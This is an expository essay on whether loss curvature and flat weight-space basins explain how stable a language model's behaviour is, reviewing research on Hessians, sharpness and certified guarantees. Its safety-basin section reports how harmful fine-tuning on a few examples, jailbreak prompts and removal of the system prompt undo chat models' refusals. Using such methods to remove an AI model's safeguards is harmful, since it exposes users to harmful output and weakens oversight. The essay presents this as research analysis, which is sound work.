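# Does the curvature of the loss around a trained language model show how stable its behaviour is?

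## What curvature, flatness and stable behaviour mean

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function it is. After training, people still change the weights by fine-tuning the model on new data, rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, or editing a few weights to change a single fact. The model can usually still do much of what it could do before.

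A common geometric explanation for this is that training leaves the model in a region where its error hardly changes when the weights move a little (a "flat" region), or where the error curves upward in every direction (a "positively curved" region). Researchers use these terms in more than one way, and whether the explanation explains anything depends on which meaning they intend.

### How training sets the weights

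Language models are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

Pretraining, the long first stage, lowers this number on a very large body of text. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) list the steps: collect a corpus, have the model predict the next word at each position, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the word that actually comes next.

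Fine-tuning continues training in much the same way on a smaller set of data, such as computer code or worked mathematics, chosen for a purpose. The weights start from their pretrained values and usually end up nearby. The model often gets better at the new task but worse at some old ones, and this decline is called forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting by recomputing the pretraining loss at the fine-tuned weights.

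That measurement involves two losses, one for the pretraining text and one for the fine-tuning data, and both are functions of the same weights. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. If a model had only two weights, we could draw the landscape as a surface whose height is the loss. Real models have billions of weights, so intuitions from hills and valleys may not carry over.

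### Slope, curvature and the quadratic approximation

The gradient, g, is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight alone increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, so the new weights equal the old weights minus ηg, where η is the learning rate. At a minimum, the gradient is zero and no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

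Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The Hessian, H, is a square table of these rates, with one row and one column per weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody writes it out. The Hessian is easier to understand through its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the loss bends independently. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss forms a steep-sided valley in that direction, zero means it doesn't bend, and a negative eigenvalue means it bends downward.

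Put slope and curvature together and you get an estimate of what happens when the weights move by some small amount Δ:

change in loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ is the slope along the move times the distance, and ½ΔᵀHΔ is half the curvature along the move times the distance squared. Late in pretraining the gradient is small, although trained language models do not sit at exact minima, so Watts and colleagues keep only the curvature term. They write the expected forgetting as ½‖Δ‖² times the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move. Expected forgetting is therefore proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples it.

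The estimate holds close to the starting point but may fail further out. Watts and colleagues concede that low curvature gives no guarantee beyond the radius within which a quadratic fits the loss. For example, the loss L = x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0. Moving from there to x = 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.0001, but moving to x = 3 raises it by 81.

### Why "flat" and "positively curved" are different claims

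If a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is L(x, y) = 50x², then the curvature at x = 0, y = 0 is 100 along x and zero along y.

If x moves to 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5. If this were a cross-entropy loss, the typical probability given to the right token would have dropped by about two fifths. The slope at the new point is 10, so gradient descent moves x back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.005, the first step takes it to 0.05 and the next to 0.025. If y moves instead, whether by 0.1 or by a thousand, the loss doesn't change and the slope stays at zero, so further training doesn't bring y back.

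The loss curves upward in the x direction and is flat in the y direction. A model might be durable because of flatness, as in the y direction, where changes don't affect the loss, or because of upward curvature, as in the x direction, where changes raise the loss and training reverses them. Both explanations can be true of one model, since it has many directions, but they cannot both be the full explanation for any single direction.

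The literature does not always reserve "flat" for zero curvature. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) describes "sharp" as strong positive curvature and "flat" as weak positive curvature. Adding a little curvature along y makes the example flat in this sense, with L = 50x² + 0.5y². Moving y by 0.1 from zero then raises the loss by 0.005, a hundredth of the rise from the same move along x. At a learning rate of 0.01, a single gradient descent step returns x to zero, while y keeps 99% of its displacement after each step and needs about 69 steps to lose half of it. The weak curvature along y causes both the small rise in loss and the slow return.

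Whether the weights return after a small displacement also depends on the learning rate. On L = 50x², each step multiplies x by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, that factor is below −1, so each step moves x to the other side of the valley and further from the minimum. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, derive the general condition that small displacements die out if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the optimiser rescales the gradient, the curvature must be rescaled too. Very strong positive curvature can therefore cause training to push the weights out of the valley unless the learning rate is small enough.

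### How researchers measure sharpness

Sharpness is, loosely, how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Papers define it differently, so Zhou and colleagues include a table of terms.

They use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a worst-case measure that gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions. Directional curvature, ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², is the curvature along one particular change Δ in the weights. It comes closest to what matters in fine-tuning, but it requires knowing the direction, which Watts and colleagues note is usually unknown during pretraining.

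Sharpness can also be measured without derivatives, by adding random noise to the weights and recording how much the loss rises on average. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case sharpness this way, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise within a set distance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that as the noise shrinks, the average rise divided by the variance of the noise tends to half the trace of the Hessian. With larger noise, this ratio differs from half the trace because the quadratic approximation no longer describes the loss at the perturbed weights. Cheng and colleagues also scale the noise to the size of each weight, as a partial remedy for the fact that rewriting a model's weights can change its curvature without changing its outputs.

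Eigenvalue methods are hard to use on large models because they need repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, and the fast attention code in modern training often lacks the second derivatives. Most studies have stopped at around 10 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) reach 7 billion by measuring critical sharpness, which takes less computation. They try the optimiser's next update at larger and smaller learning rates and find the smallest rate at which the loss goes up. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate. The search typically takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

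The 2 comes from the quadratic approximation, in which the loss along a downhill step falls and then rises. With plain gradient descent, it returns to its starting value when the learning rate equals 2 divided by the curvature along the gradient. In this setting, critical sharpness approximates that curvature, which cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue. Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, rescales the slope of each weight before stepping, so critical sharpness is on a different scale from ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖². Kalra and colleagues also define a relative version, which takes the update computed from one loss, such as the loss on fine-tuning data, and finds the point at which another loss, such as the loss on pretraining text, begins to rise.

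These measures can disagree about which of two models is sharper. The table compares two invented losses, each with 1,000 weights and a minimum at zero. The noise row uses the minimum as its starting point, while the critical sharpness row uses a point away from the minimum, where the gradient is not zero.

| Measure | L = 50x₁² (the other 999 weights have no effect) | L = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²) |
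|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 100 | 1,000 |
| Directional curvature | from 0 to 100, depending on direction | 1 in every direction |
| Average rise under noise (standard deviation 0.1 per weight) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Critical sharpness (plain gradient descent) | 100 | 1 |

The loss on the left is a hundred times sharper when measured by its largest eigenvalue, but the loss on the right is ten times sharper when measured by its trace. Random noise raises the loss more on the right. A move of length 0.1 along x₁ raises it more on the left, by 0.5 compared with 0.005 on the right. Calling a model "flat" is therefore incomplete without naming the measure or the direction.

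### Flat minima began as an idea about generalisation

The idea of a flat minimum predates large language models and had a different purpose. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) wanted networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on examples absent from their training data. Their fuller account, *Flat Minima* (1997), argues that a sharp minimum requires weights specified to high precision, whereas at a flat one many of the weights can be imprecise. Imprecise weights take fewer bits to write down, and the minimum description length principle in statistics favours models with short descriptions as more likely to generalise.

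They then built an algorithm that searched for flat minima. In one test, small networks learned to sort 200 noisy points into two classes, a task on which no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained to find flat minima ended between 0.00 and 0.25 above it. Their formal definition of a flat minimum required every set of weights in the region to give almost the same outputs, as well as a low and steady error. Measures based only on the loss leave out the requirement about outputs.

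Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to deeper networks. They trained six image and speech classifiers with small batches, computing each gradient from 256 examples, and with large batches, using a tenth of the training set. All six did worse on test data with the large batches, by about 0.2 to more than 5 percentage points, even though both methods fitted the training data closely. The large-batch solutions were also sharper, usually by a factor of ten or more, on a measure based on the highest loss within a small box around the weights. Even at these sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a subspace of around 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

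*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which makes flatness an explicit training goal. SAM lowers the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. Each step moves the weights by ρ in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations where ordinary training takes one. The aim was again to improve generalisation, and on one standard image benchmark SAM cut a network's test error from 18.8% to 16.5%.

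Researchers still disagree about how well sharpness predicts generalisation. According to Kalra and colleagues, flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others. Cheng and colleagues predict generalisation well in many settings by combining sharpness with a measure of the model's complexity, though some cases remain unexplained. In their experiments, sharpness measured with sizeable changes to the weights often predicted generalisation where curvature at a point did not.

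### Three senses of stable behaviour

A model generalises well if it performs well on new examples without any change to its weights. This is separate from whether its behaviour, meaning what it writes in response to prompts, is stable. "Stable" can mean at least three things here.

Tolerance to weight changes means that behaviour stays the same when someone adds noise to the weights, rounds them or fine-tunes them. Return under training means that further training undoes a change to the weights. The slope of the pretraining loss pulls the weights back only while training continues on that loss, because fine-tuning on other data follows the slope of a different loss. Tolerance to input changes means that behaviour stays the same when the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes, for instance when a user rewords a question or an attacker adds a string of odd characters.

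A model can have one of these kinds of stability without the others. Suppose a model has parameters x and y, and its loss is L = 50x². Changing y doesn't affect the loss, so the model tolerates the change, but training never reverses it. Moving x away from 0 raises the loss immediately, and training then brings x back.

Tolerance to input changes can also vary independently of the other properties. Suppose that a weight affects the output only when a certain rare phrase appears in the prompt, and that the phrase never occurs in the text on which researchers compute the loss. The loss is then perfectly flat along that weight, and changing the weight doesn't alter the model's behaviour on that text, but a prompt containing the phrase may still produce an entirely different output. Or suppose that a model gives every prompt the same answer, which is stored in a single weight. Rewording a prompt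 then has no effect on the answer, but changing the weight changes the answer to every prompt. The Hessian describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not in the prompt, so a link between curvature and tolerance to rewording needs a separate argument or experiment.

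## The view that flat regions are regions of stable behaviour

The most direct explanation for why a model still performs well after its weights are changed is that the new weights lie in a flat region. If performance barely varies anywhere near the trained weights, a small change to them should do little harm, and the original weights don't need to be restored afterwards. This explanation covers only tolerance to weight changes.

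Researchers who defend this view tend to talk about basins rather than curvature. A basin is a region of weights within which a given score, such as the share of programming tasks a model solves, stays nearly constant. The Hessian describes the loss only very close to the trained weights, while a basin's width shows how far the weights can move before the score changes much, which is more useful to someone about to fine-tune the model. If fine-tuning moves the weights by less than the basin's width, the old abilities should survive. The main evidence comes from adding random noise to the weights, so the argument depends heavily on how closely the effects of random noise match those of fine-tuning.

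### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the flat region they found around chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Within this region, small changes to a model's weights leave it safe. They were trying to explain why other researchers could remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 by fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, a result that had suggested any small change to a refusing model's weights would make it unsafe.

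They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. For each model they drew a random direction and rescaled it so that its length in each layer matched the length of that layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They then added α times this direction to the weights, so at α = 0.1 every layer moves by a tenth of its length. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond that range.

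At each point, the perturbed model answered 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Peng and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. Near the original weights, the attack success rate stayed at its original low level. Further out, it rose "as steep as a step function". They found the same pattern when a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers, and when they used another set of harmful requests.

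Broken language explains only part of the rise. Along one random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat stayed fluent for α between about −0.4 and 0.4. At α = −0.25, it correctly solved an arithmetic problem about a company's software spending but also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but failed the arithmetic problem, saying the question was unclear. At α = ±0.5, it produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

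To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. They subtract the attack success rate from 100 at each sampled point and average the results over α between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds, it measures a basin's depth better than its width, and they leave a measure of width to future work. VISAGE separates models that look alike at their original weights, where the four models had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on all 520 AdvBench requests. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.26 (77.37 in a second table).

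If VISAGE measures durability, Llama-2 should hold up better than Vicuna under harmful fine-tuning, and it did, but only slightly. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on the 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama-2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. This is the order VISAGE predicts, but the comparison covers only two models, and fine-tuning removed most of the refusals in both.

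Peng and colleagues explain the damage as the result of the weights leaving the basin. They saved the weights after each of five passes through the harmful data and plotted them on the line from the original model to the final one. Each pass moved the weights further from the original model until they left the basin. When they mixed 100 safe examples in with the 100 harmful ones, the weights stayed inside the basin and the attack success rate stayed close to zero. They conclude that the model keeps refusing harmful requests as long as fine-tuning keeps the weights within the basin.

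That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because these plots use the attack success rate to locate the basin's edge. Saying that a model has left the basin therefore partly repeats that it no longer refuses. *AsFT* (2025), which builds a fine-tuning method around the safety basin, explicitly defines the basin this way, as the set of displacements along two random directions, up to a maximum size in each, that keep the attack success rate below a threshold. To predict the failure, one would have to measure the basin beforehand and then show that the fine-tuned weights fall outside it. VISAGE is a step towards this, since it can be computed without knowing the fine-tuning data, but it samples random directions, whereas the plots of fine-tuning use directions chosen to pass through the fine-tuned models.

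A basin also depends on the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Removing it from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, an earlier version of the Mistral model, cut the VISAGE score from 74.11 to 20.78 with the weights unchanged. Four of six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, worked on the original Llama-2-7B-chat, but they were much less effective on some slightly perturbed copies. So within the same neighbourhood of weights, the model's refusal of plain harmful requests was stable but its response to jailbreaks was not.

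### Basins for general ability

Peng and colleagues believed that basins were specific to safety. When they tested Llama-2-7B-chat on exam questions in algebra, American history and foreign policy, they saw no plateau. Scores changed gradually with α, and in one subject they peaked at α = 0.2 rather than at the original weights. This evidence was weak because it came from a single random direction, and the algebra and foreign policy tests have only 100 questions each, so a shift of a few points could easily be chance.

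Chen, Dong and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), which appeared at a conference as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026). Their work is the fullest defence of the flatness view for language models. They found basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety.

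They used the chat versions of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They added an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They ran four tests on the results: MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects; GSM8K, school-level arithmetic word problems; HumanEval, short Python programming tasks; and AdvBench. All four have a plateau, where the noisy model performs about as well as the original.

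The coding results for Qwen2.5-7B show how the plateau ends. The model scores 0.88 without noise and 0.54 at σ = 0.0045. Raising the noise by a third, to σ = 0.006, reduces the score to zero.

The quadratic approximation puts the average rise in loss at half of σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so increasing σ from 0.0045 to 0.006 multiplies the rise by about 1.8. That formula has no threshold, so the approximation alone would not predict a plateau with a cliff at its edge. This shape makes more sense given how a model picks its words.

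A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and here we assume it always picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose the right token leads the runner-up by 2, and noise in the weights shifts this lead by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5. The lead then disappears about three times in 100,000. If the noise doubles, it disappears about 2.3% of the time. If a 200-token answer is correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer falls from 99% to 1%. Until the noise is comparable to the lead, the model writes the same text as before, even though its probabilities, and therefore its loss, have already changed.

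Some evidence from small models fits this picture. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) covers 72 language models with 30 million to 600 million weights, each trained with either the AdamW or the Muon optimiser. For each token a model predicted correctly, the researchers divided a margin by a spread, then took the median of these ratios. They also measured how large a perturbation of the weights was needed to raise the loss on unseen text by 0.05 or 0.1. Models with a higher median ratio tolerated larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.83 at both thresholds. The correlation was higher among models trained with the same optimiser, at 0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon. Because the study measured tolerance by the loss, it supports the idea that margins protect a model but doesn't show that they produce the cliffs in test scores.

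Larger models also withstand more noise, as Chen and colleagues found by comparing models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The advantage of the larger models is greater than the values of σ alone show, because the length of the noise vector is about σ times the square root of the number of weights. At the same σ, the vector is eight times as long in the 32-billion-weight model as in the 0.5-billion-weight one. Wider layers also usually start training with smaller weights, so a given σ is larger relative to the weights. Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer and saw the same trend, with a wider safety basin for Llama-2-13B-chat than for the 7-billion-weight version.

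Chen and colleagues build a general account of training from these results. In their account, pretraining creates a broad basin for basic abilities such as using language, and fine-tuning then creates narrower basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. Later fine-tuning for a harmless purpose should preserve the earlier abilities as long as it keeps the model inside their basins. If this is right, a developer could widen the basin once, before release, and protect the model against many later changes without having to foresee them. They propose an optimiser that trains with noise to widen the basin.

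They claim that the basin is flat in most directions, not all. They found that the loss is sharp along the worst directions and that harmful fine-tuning moves the model nearly along them. One objection to their claim is that pass-or-fail scoring creates some of the plateau, although the logits example shows how a model's text could stay the same for a while under any scoring.

### How much noise the basin tolerates

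Chen and colleagues claim that over 90% of random directions, their figure for "most directions", leave the model's performance intact at σ = 0.01. Their own table contradicts this for Qwen2.5-7B, which can no longer solve any coding tasks at σ = 0.006. The larger noise at σ = 0.01 is very unlikely to restore that ability.

Elsewhere, the paper gives the 90% figure for noise of σ = 0.003 in its theoretical part, and for both 0.01 and 0.03 in an appendix. A stricter test of the claim stops at 0.003, so that value has the best support. Chen and colleagues also use it to illustrate their theorem. Twice that much noise wipes out Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability.

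These differences matter because, in the theorem, σ sets how far fine-tuning can move the weights before the guarantee no longer applies.

### From random noise to a guarantee

Noise experiments test random changes to the weights, but fine-tuning does not change the weights at random. Chen and colleagues try to address this with randomised smoothing, a technique first used to certify image classifiers against small, malicious changes to a picture. They apply it to the weights to get a lower limit on performance after a change in any direction, including one that an attacker picks.

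The theorem is about a smoothed score. Take any test score that lies between 0 and 1. Make many copies of the model, add fresh noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each, test them all and average the results. Call this average p. If someone then moves the original weights by a total distance ‖Δ‖ and repeats the procedure around the new position, the theorem guarantees that

smoothed score after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

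Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

The formula comes from the least favourable landscape consistent with p. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the trained weights. A fraction p of them succeed, but the locations of the failures are unknown. Moving the weights by Δ shifts the whole cloud, and the success rate falls most if all the failures lie on the side the cloud moves towards, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to Δ.

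Along any single direction, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, however many weights the model has. For a fraction p of the cloud to fall short of the wall, the wall must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. The move brings the centre closer to the wall by ‖Δ‖, leaving a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the fraction of the shifted cloud that still falls short of the wall, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ). No other arrangement of successes and failures gives a lower score, so this fraction is the guaranteed minimum.

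Chen and colleagues give an example in which σ is 0.003 and the smoothed score is at least 0.9. The score could then drop sharply at a distance of only 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038, from the trained weights. The table shows what the theorem guarantees as the weights move.

| Total distance moved | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.00384 | 0.50 |
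| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

A distance of 0.003 is a much smaller allowance than the noise of 0.003 that did little harm. The noise's σ of 0.003 is the typical change to each weight, while the 0.003 in the table is the length of the change over all the weights together. Spread evenly over the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a change of that length moves each weight by about 0.00000003.

The noise vector is much longer. Its length is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights, so with σ = 0.003 and d = 7.6 billion it is roughly 260. The model therefore performs well at a distance of 260 in nearly every random direction, but the theorem guarantees a smoothed score of one half only out to 0.0038, about 1/68,000 as far.

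Both figures are correct, because a random vector in billions of dimensions can be very long and still have only a tiny component along any one direction chosen beforehand. Here the vector's length is 260, and that component is typically about 0.003, so a wall at 0.0038 in one direction would disrupt only a tenth of the noisy copies. A fine-tuning step, however, can move entirely in that direction and reach the wall after a distance of only 0.0038.

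### The guarantee and real fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues list how far several fine-tuning runs moved the weights, from 0.071 to 1,820.83, and compare these distances with a basin size of 250.99. That size is 0.003 times the square root of 7 billion, so it is the length of the noise vector. Runs that moved the weights less than this count as staying within the basin.

The length of the noise vector, 250.99, is the wrong length to use when applying the theorem. The shortest run moves 0.071, which is far less than 250.99 but more than 18 times the distance at which the guarantee has dropped to one half. It is also about 24 times as far as the noise typically moves in that run's direction. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the formula gives a guaranteed score of less than 10⁻¹¹⁰ at a distance of 0.071. The longest run is seven times as long as even the noise vector.

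The guarantee is too weak whichever of the paper's values of σ is right. Even if 90% performance did hold at σ = 0.03, the most generous of them, the guaranteed score would still fall to one half at a distance of 0.038, about half the length of the shortest run. To guarantee a score of one half over that run's full length of 0.071, a model would need a smoothed score of 0.9 at σ = 0.055, which is nine times the noise that reduces the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B to zero.

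Even rounding a model's weights for storage can take it outside the guaranteed range. If typical weights are around 0.02, converting them from 32 bits to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, shifts each by about 0.000035 on average. Across 7.6 billion weights, this moves the model a distance of about 3. In practice such rounding usually does little damage, and the same is true of a good deal of fine-tuning. The theorem can't explain this, since it allows for total failure in both cases.

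Another limit is that the guarantee covers only the smoothed score, which is the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. People use the model without added noise, and that model could do better or worse than the average. For the guarantee to apply in practice, a developer would have to add noise to the weights before the model answers and accept any resulting loss of quality.

The theorem shows that a basin in random directions somewhat limits the harm that any change can do, even a malicious one, and that the distance over which this guarantee holds grows in proportion to σ. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to enlarge basins, and they use a related argument for changes to the input. But the distance is currently so short that doubling it several times would not cover the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning.

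No proof that uses only p and σ can give a stronger guarantee, because the landscape with a flat wall meets this one exactly. The remaining evidence for the flatness view is the experimental finding that models can take a great deal of random noise in their weights before they fail, and that larger models can take more. Applying this finding to fine-tuning requires a further premise, that fine-tuning moves the weights in directions about as harmless as random ones.

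## The view that positive curvature holds a model in place

On the positive-curvature view, a model's behaviour lasts because further training returns the weights to a minimum after a change moves them away. This requires that there is a minimum to return to and that someone keeps training the model on the original loss. Unlike the flatness view, it doesn't require most changes to be harmless.

### How the weights return

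Suppose the weights start at a minimum and something moves them a distance d along one eigenvector of the Hessian, with eigenvalue λ. Under the quadratic approximation, the loss rises by ½λd² and the slope becomes λd. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so the new displacement is

d − ηλd = (1 − ηλ)d

Each later step multiplies the displacement by the same factor. The displacement shrinks to zero only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and less than 2/η.

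In the earlier example L = 50x², λ is 100. The table shows what happens to a displacement of 0.1 at three learning rates.

| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per step, 1 − ηλ | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Displacement after 1 step | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| After 2 steps | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After 3 steps | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Excess loss after 3 steps | 0 | 0.5 | 32 |

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate, η, for every direction, so stronger curvature, λ, speeds the return from a displacement only up to λ = 1/η. At η = 0.01, a displacement along a direction with λ = 200 never shrinks.

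Optimisers used in practice change the threshold. Kalra and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, lowers it from 2/η to 2/η − γ, where γ is the strength of the decay. For Adam, they multiply this threshold by (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ controls how much the optimiser averages over past gradients. The multiplier is 19 at the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, but the resulting threshold applies to curvature that Adam has rescaled. Weight decay also moves weights along perfectly flat directions, but it pulls them towards zero rather than towards their trained values.

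Training on small batches adds noise to each gradient, so the weights keep fluctuating near the minimum. If this noise has standard deviation s along a direction with curvature λ, the variance of the displacement settles at ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), where η is the learning rate. At a small learning rate and with equal noise, the weights move about ten times as far from the minimum along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature.

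Language models seem to train close to the limit of stability. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million weights and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic and continued training on it with different learning rates and batch sizes. For most of training, the checkpoints were within a factor of 2 of the settings at which training on the quadratic diverges. Halving the learning rate always made training on the quadratic stable. With large batches, the limit is the 2/η threshold, so each step multiplies a displacement along the sharpest directions by a factor close to −1, and the displacement barely shrinks.

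*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that many runs were close to the limit, except after the learning rate had decayed far enough or when batches were very small. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the small-batch result arose because those tests ran for at most 50 steps, too few to reveal a slow divergence.

### The return needs training on the original loss

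Once a developer releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed. If rounding has moved a weight by 0.1, the weight stays there, because nobody is computing gradients to move it back. In the example with λ = 100, the positive curvature makes the loss 0.5 higher for as long as people use the model.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a different loss from the one the model was first trained on. Suppose the old loss for a single weight x is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, and the new loss is ½μ(x − a)², with its minimum at x = a. Training on the new loss alone takes x to a, whatever the value of λ. The old curvature affects only how much the old loss rises, which is ½λa².

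The old curvature starts to matter if the developer mixes in old data. If a fraction p of the training loss comes from the old data, x settles at

(1 − p)μa / (pλ + (1 − p)μ)

With λ = 100, μ = 1 and a = 1, training without old data takes x to 1 and raises the old loss by 50. If the old data makes up a tenth of the mixture, x stops at 0.083 and the old loss rises by only 0.34.

Kalra and colleagues tested mixtures like this by training OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, on a further one billion tokens of pretraining text and mathematical text, varying the proportions and the learning rate. Scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, rose most with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but these settings hurt scores on MMLU, a test of general exam questions. The best compromise had about 60% pretraining text. They also warn that once fine-tuning has raised the pretraining loss, further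 steps are not guaranteed to lower it again unless the mixture includes pretraining data.

### Whether trained language models are at minima

A point where the gradient is zero may be a saddle instead of a minimum. At a saddle with a negative eigenvalue, the loss falls on both sides along at least one direction. Each step multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 − ηλ, which is greater than 1 at every learning rate because λ is negative. With λ = −1 and η = 0.01, the displacement grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. Cai and colleagues point out that lowering the learning rate slows this escape but cannot stop it.

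Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that a model late in training stays close to a minimum where every eigenvalue is positive. Direct measurements of the Hessian do not support this:

- Cai and colleagues found persistent negative curvature in all their language-model pretraining runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. The most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one.
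- Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in their 150-million-weight models too. After they rescaled the Hessian to match Adam, some of the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones, or larger. They suspect that neurons which almost never activate cause this, because Adam divides by a number close to zero for such weights.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, measured a pretrained LLaMA-3 model with about a billion weights. Its main layers had a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues, while the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had none below zero.
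- Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights.

The evidence from the largest model is the weakest. Granziol and Juarev used only ten rounds of their estimation method, on short passages from Wikipedia, and call the result "only indicative" because OpenAI has not published the training data. A model could be at a minimum of its own training loss and still show negative curvature on other text. This objection doesn't apply to Cai and colleagues or to Meterez and colleagues, who trained their own models and so knew their training data.

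Negative curvature doesn't make real training diverge, however, even though the quadratic approximation predicts that it will. Cai and colleagues call this mismatch the "Edge of Convexity". The Hessian changes as the weights move, so a direction along which the loss curves downward at one point may not curve downward at another.

A bowl-shaped approximation of the loss can predict training well. Meterez and colleagues built one from the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the model's outputs are treated as linear in its weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Starting from checkpoints 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the training budget. From the halfway point, it stayed that accurate for only 0 to 1.9% of the budget. The learning rate gradually fell in these runs,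 and the predictions were much worse when it stayed constant.

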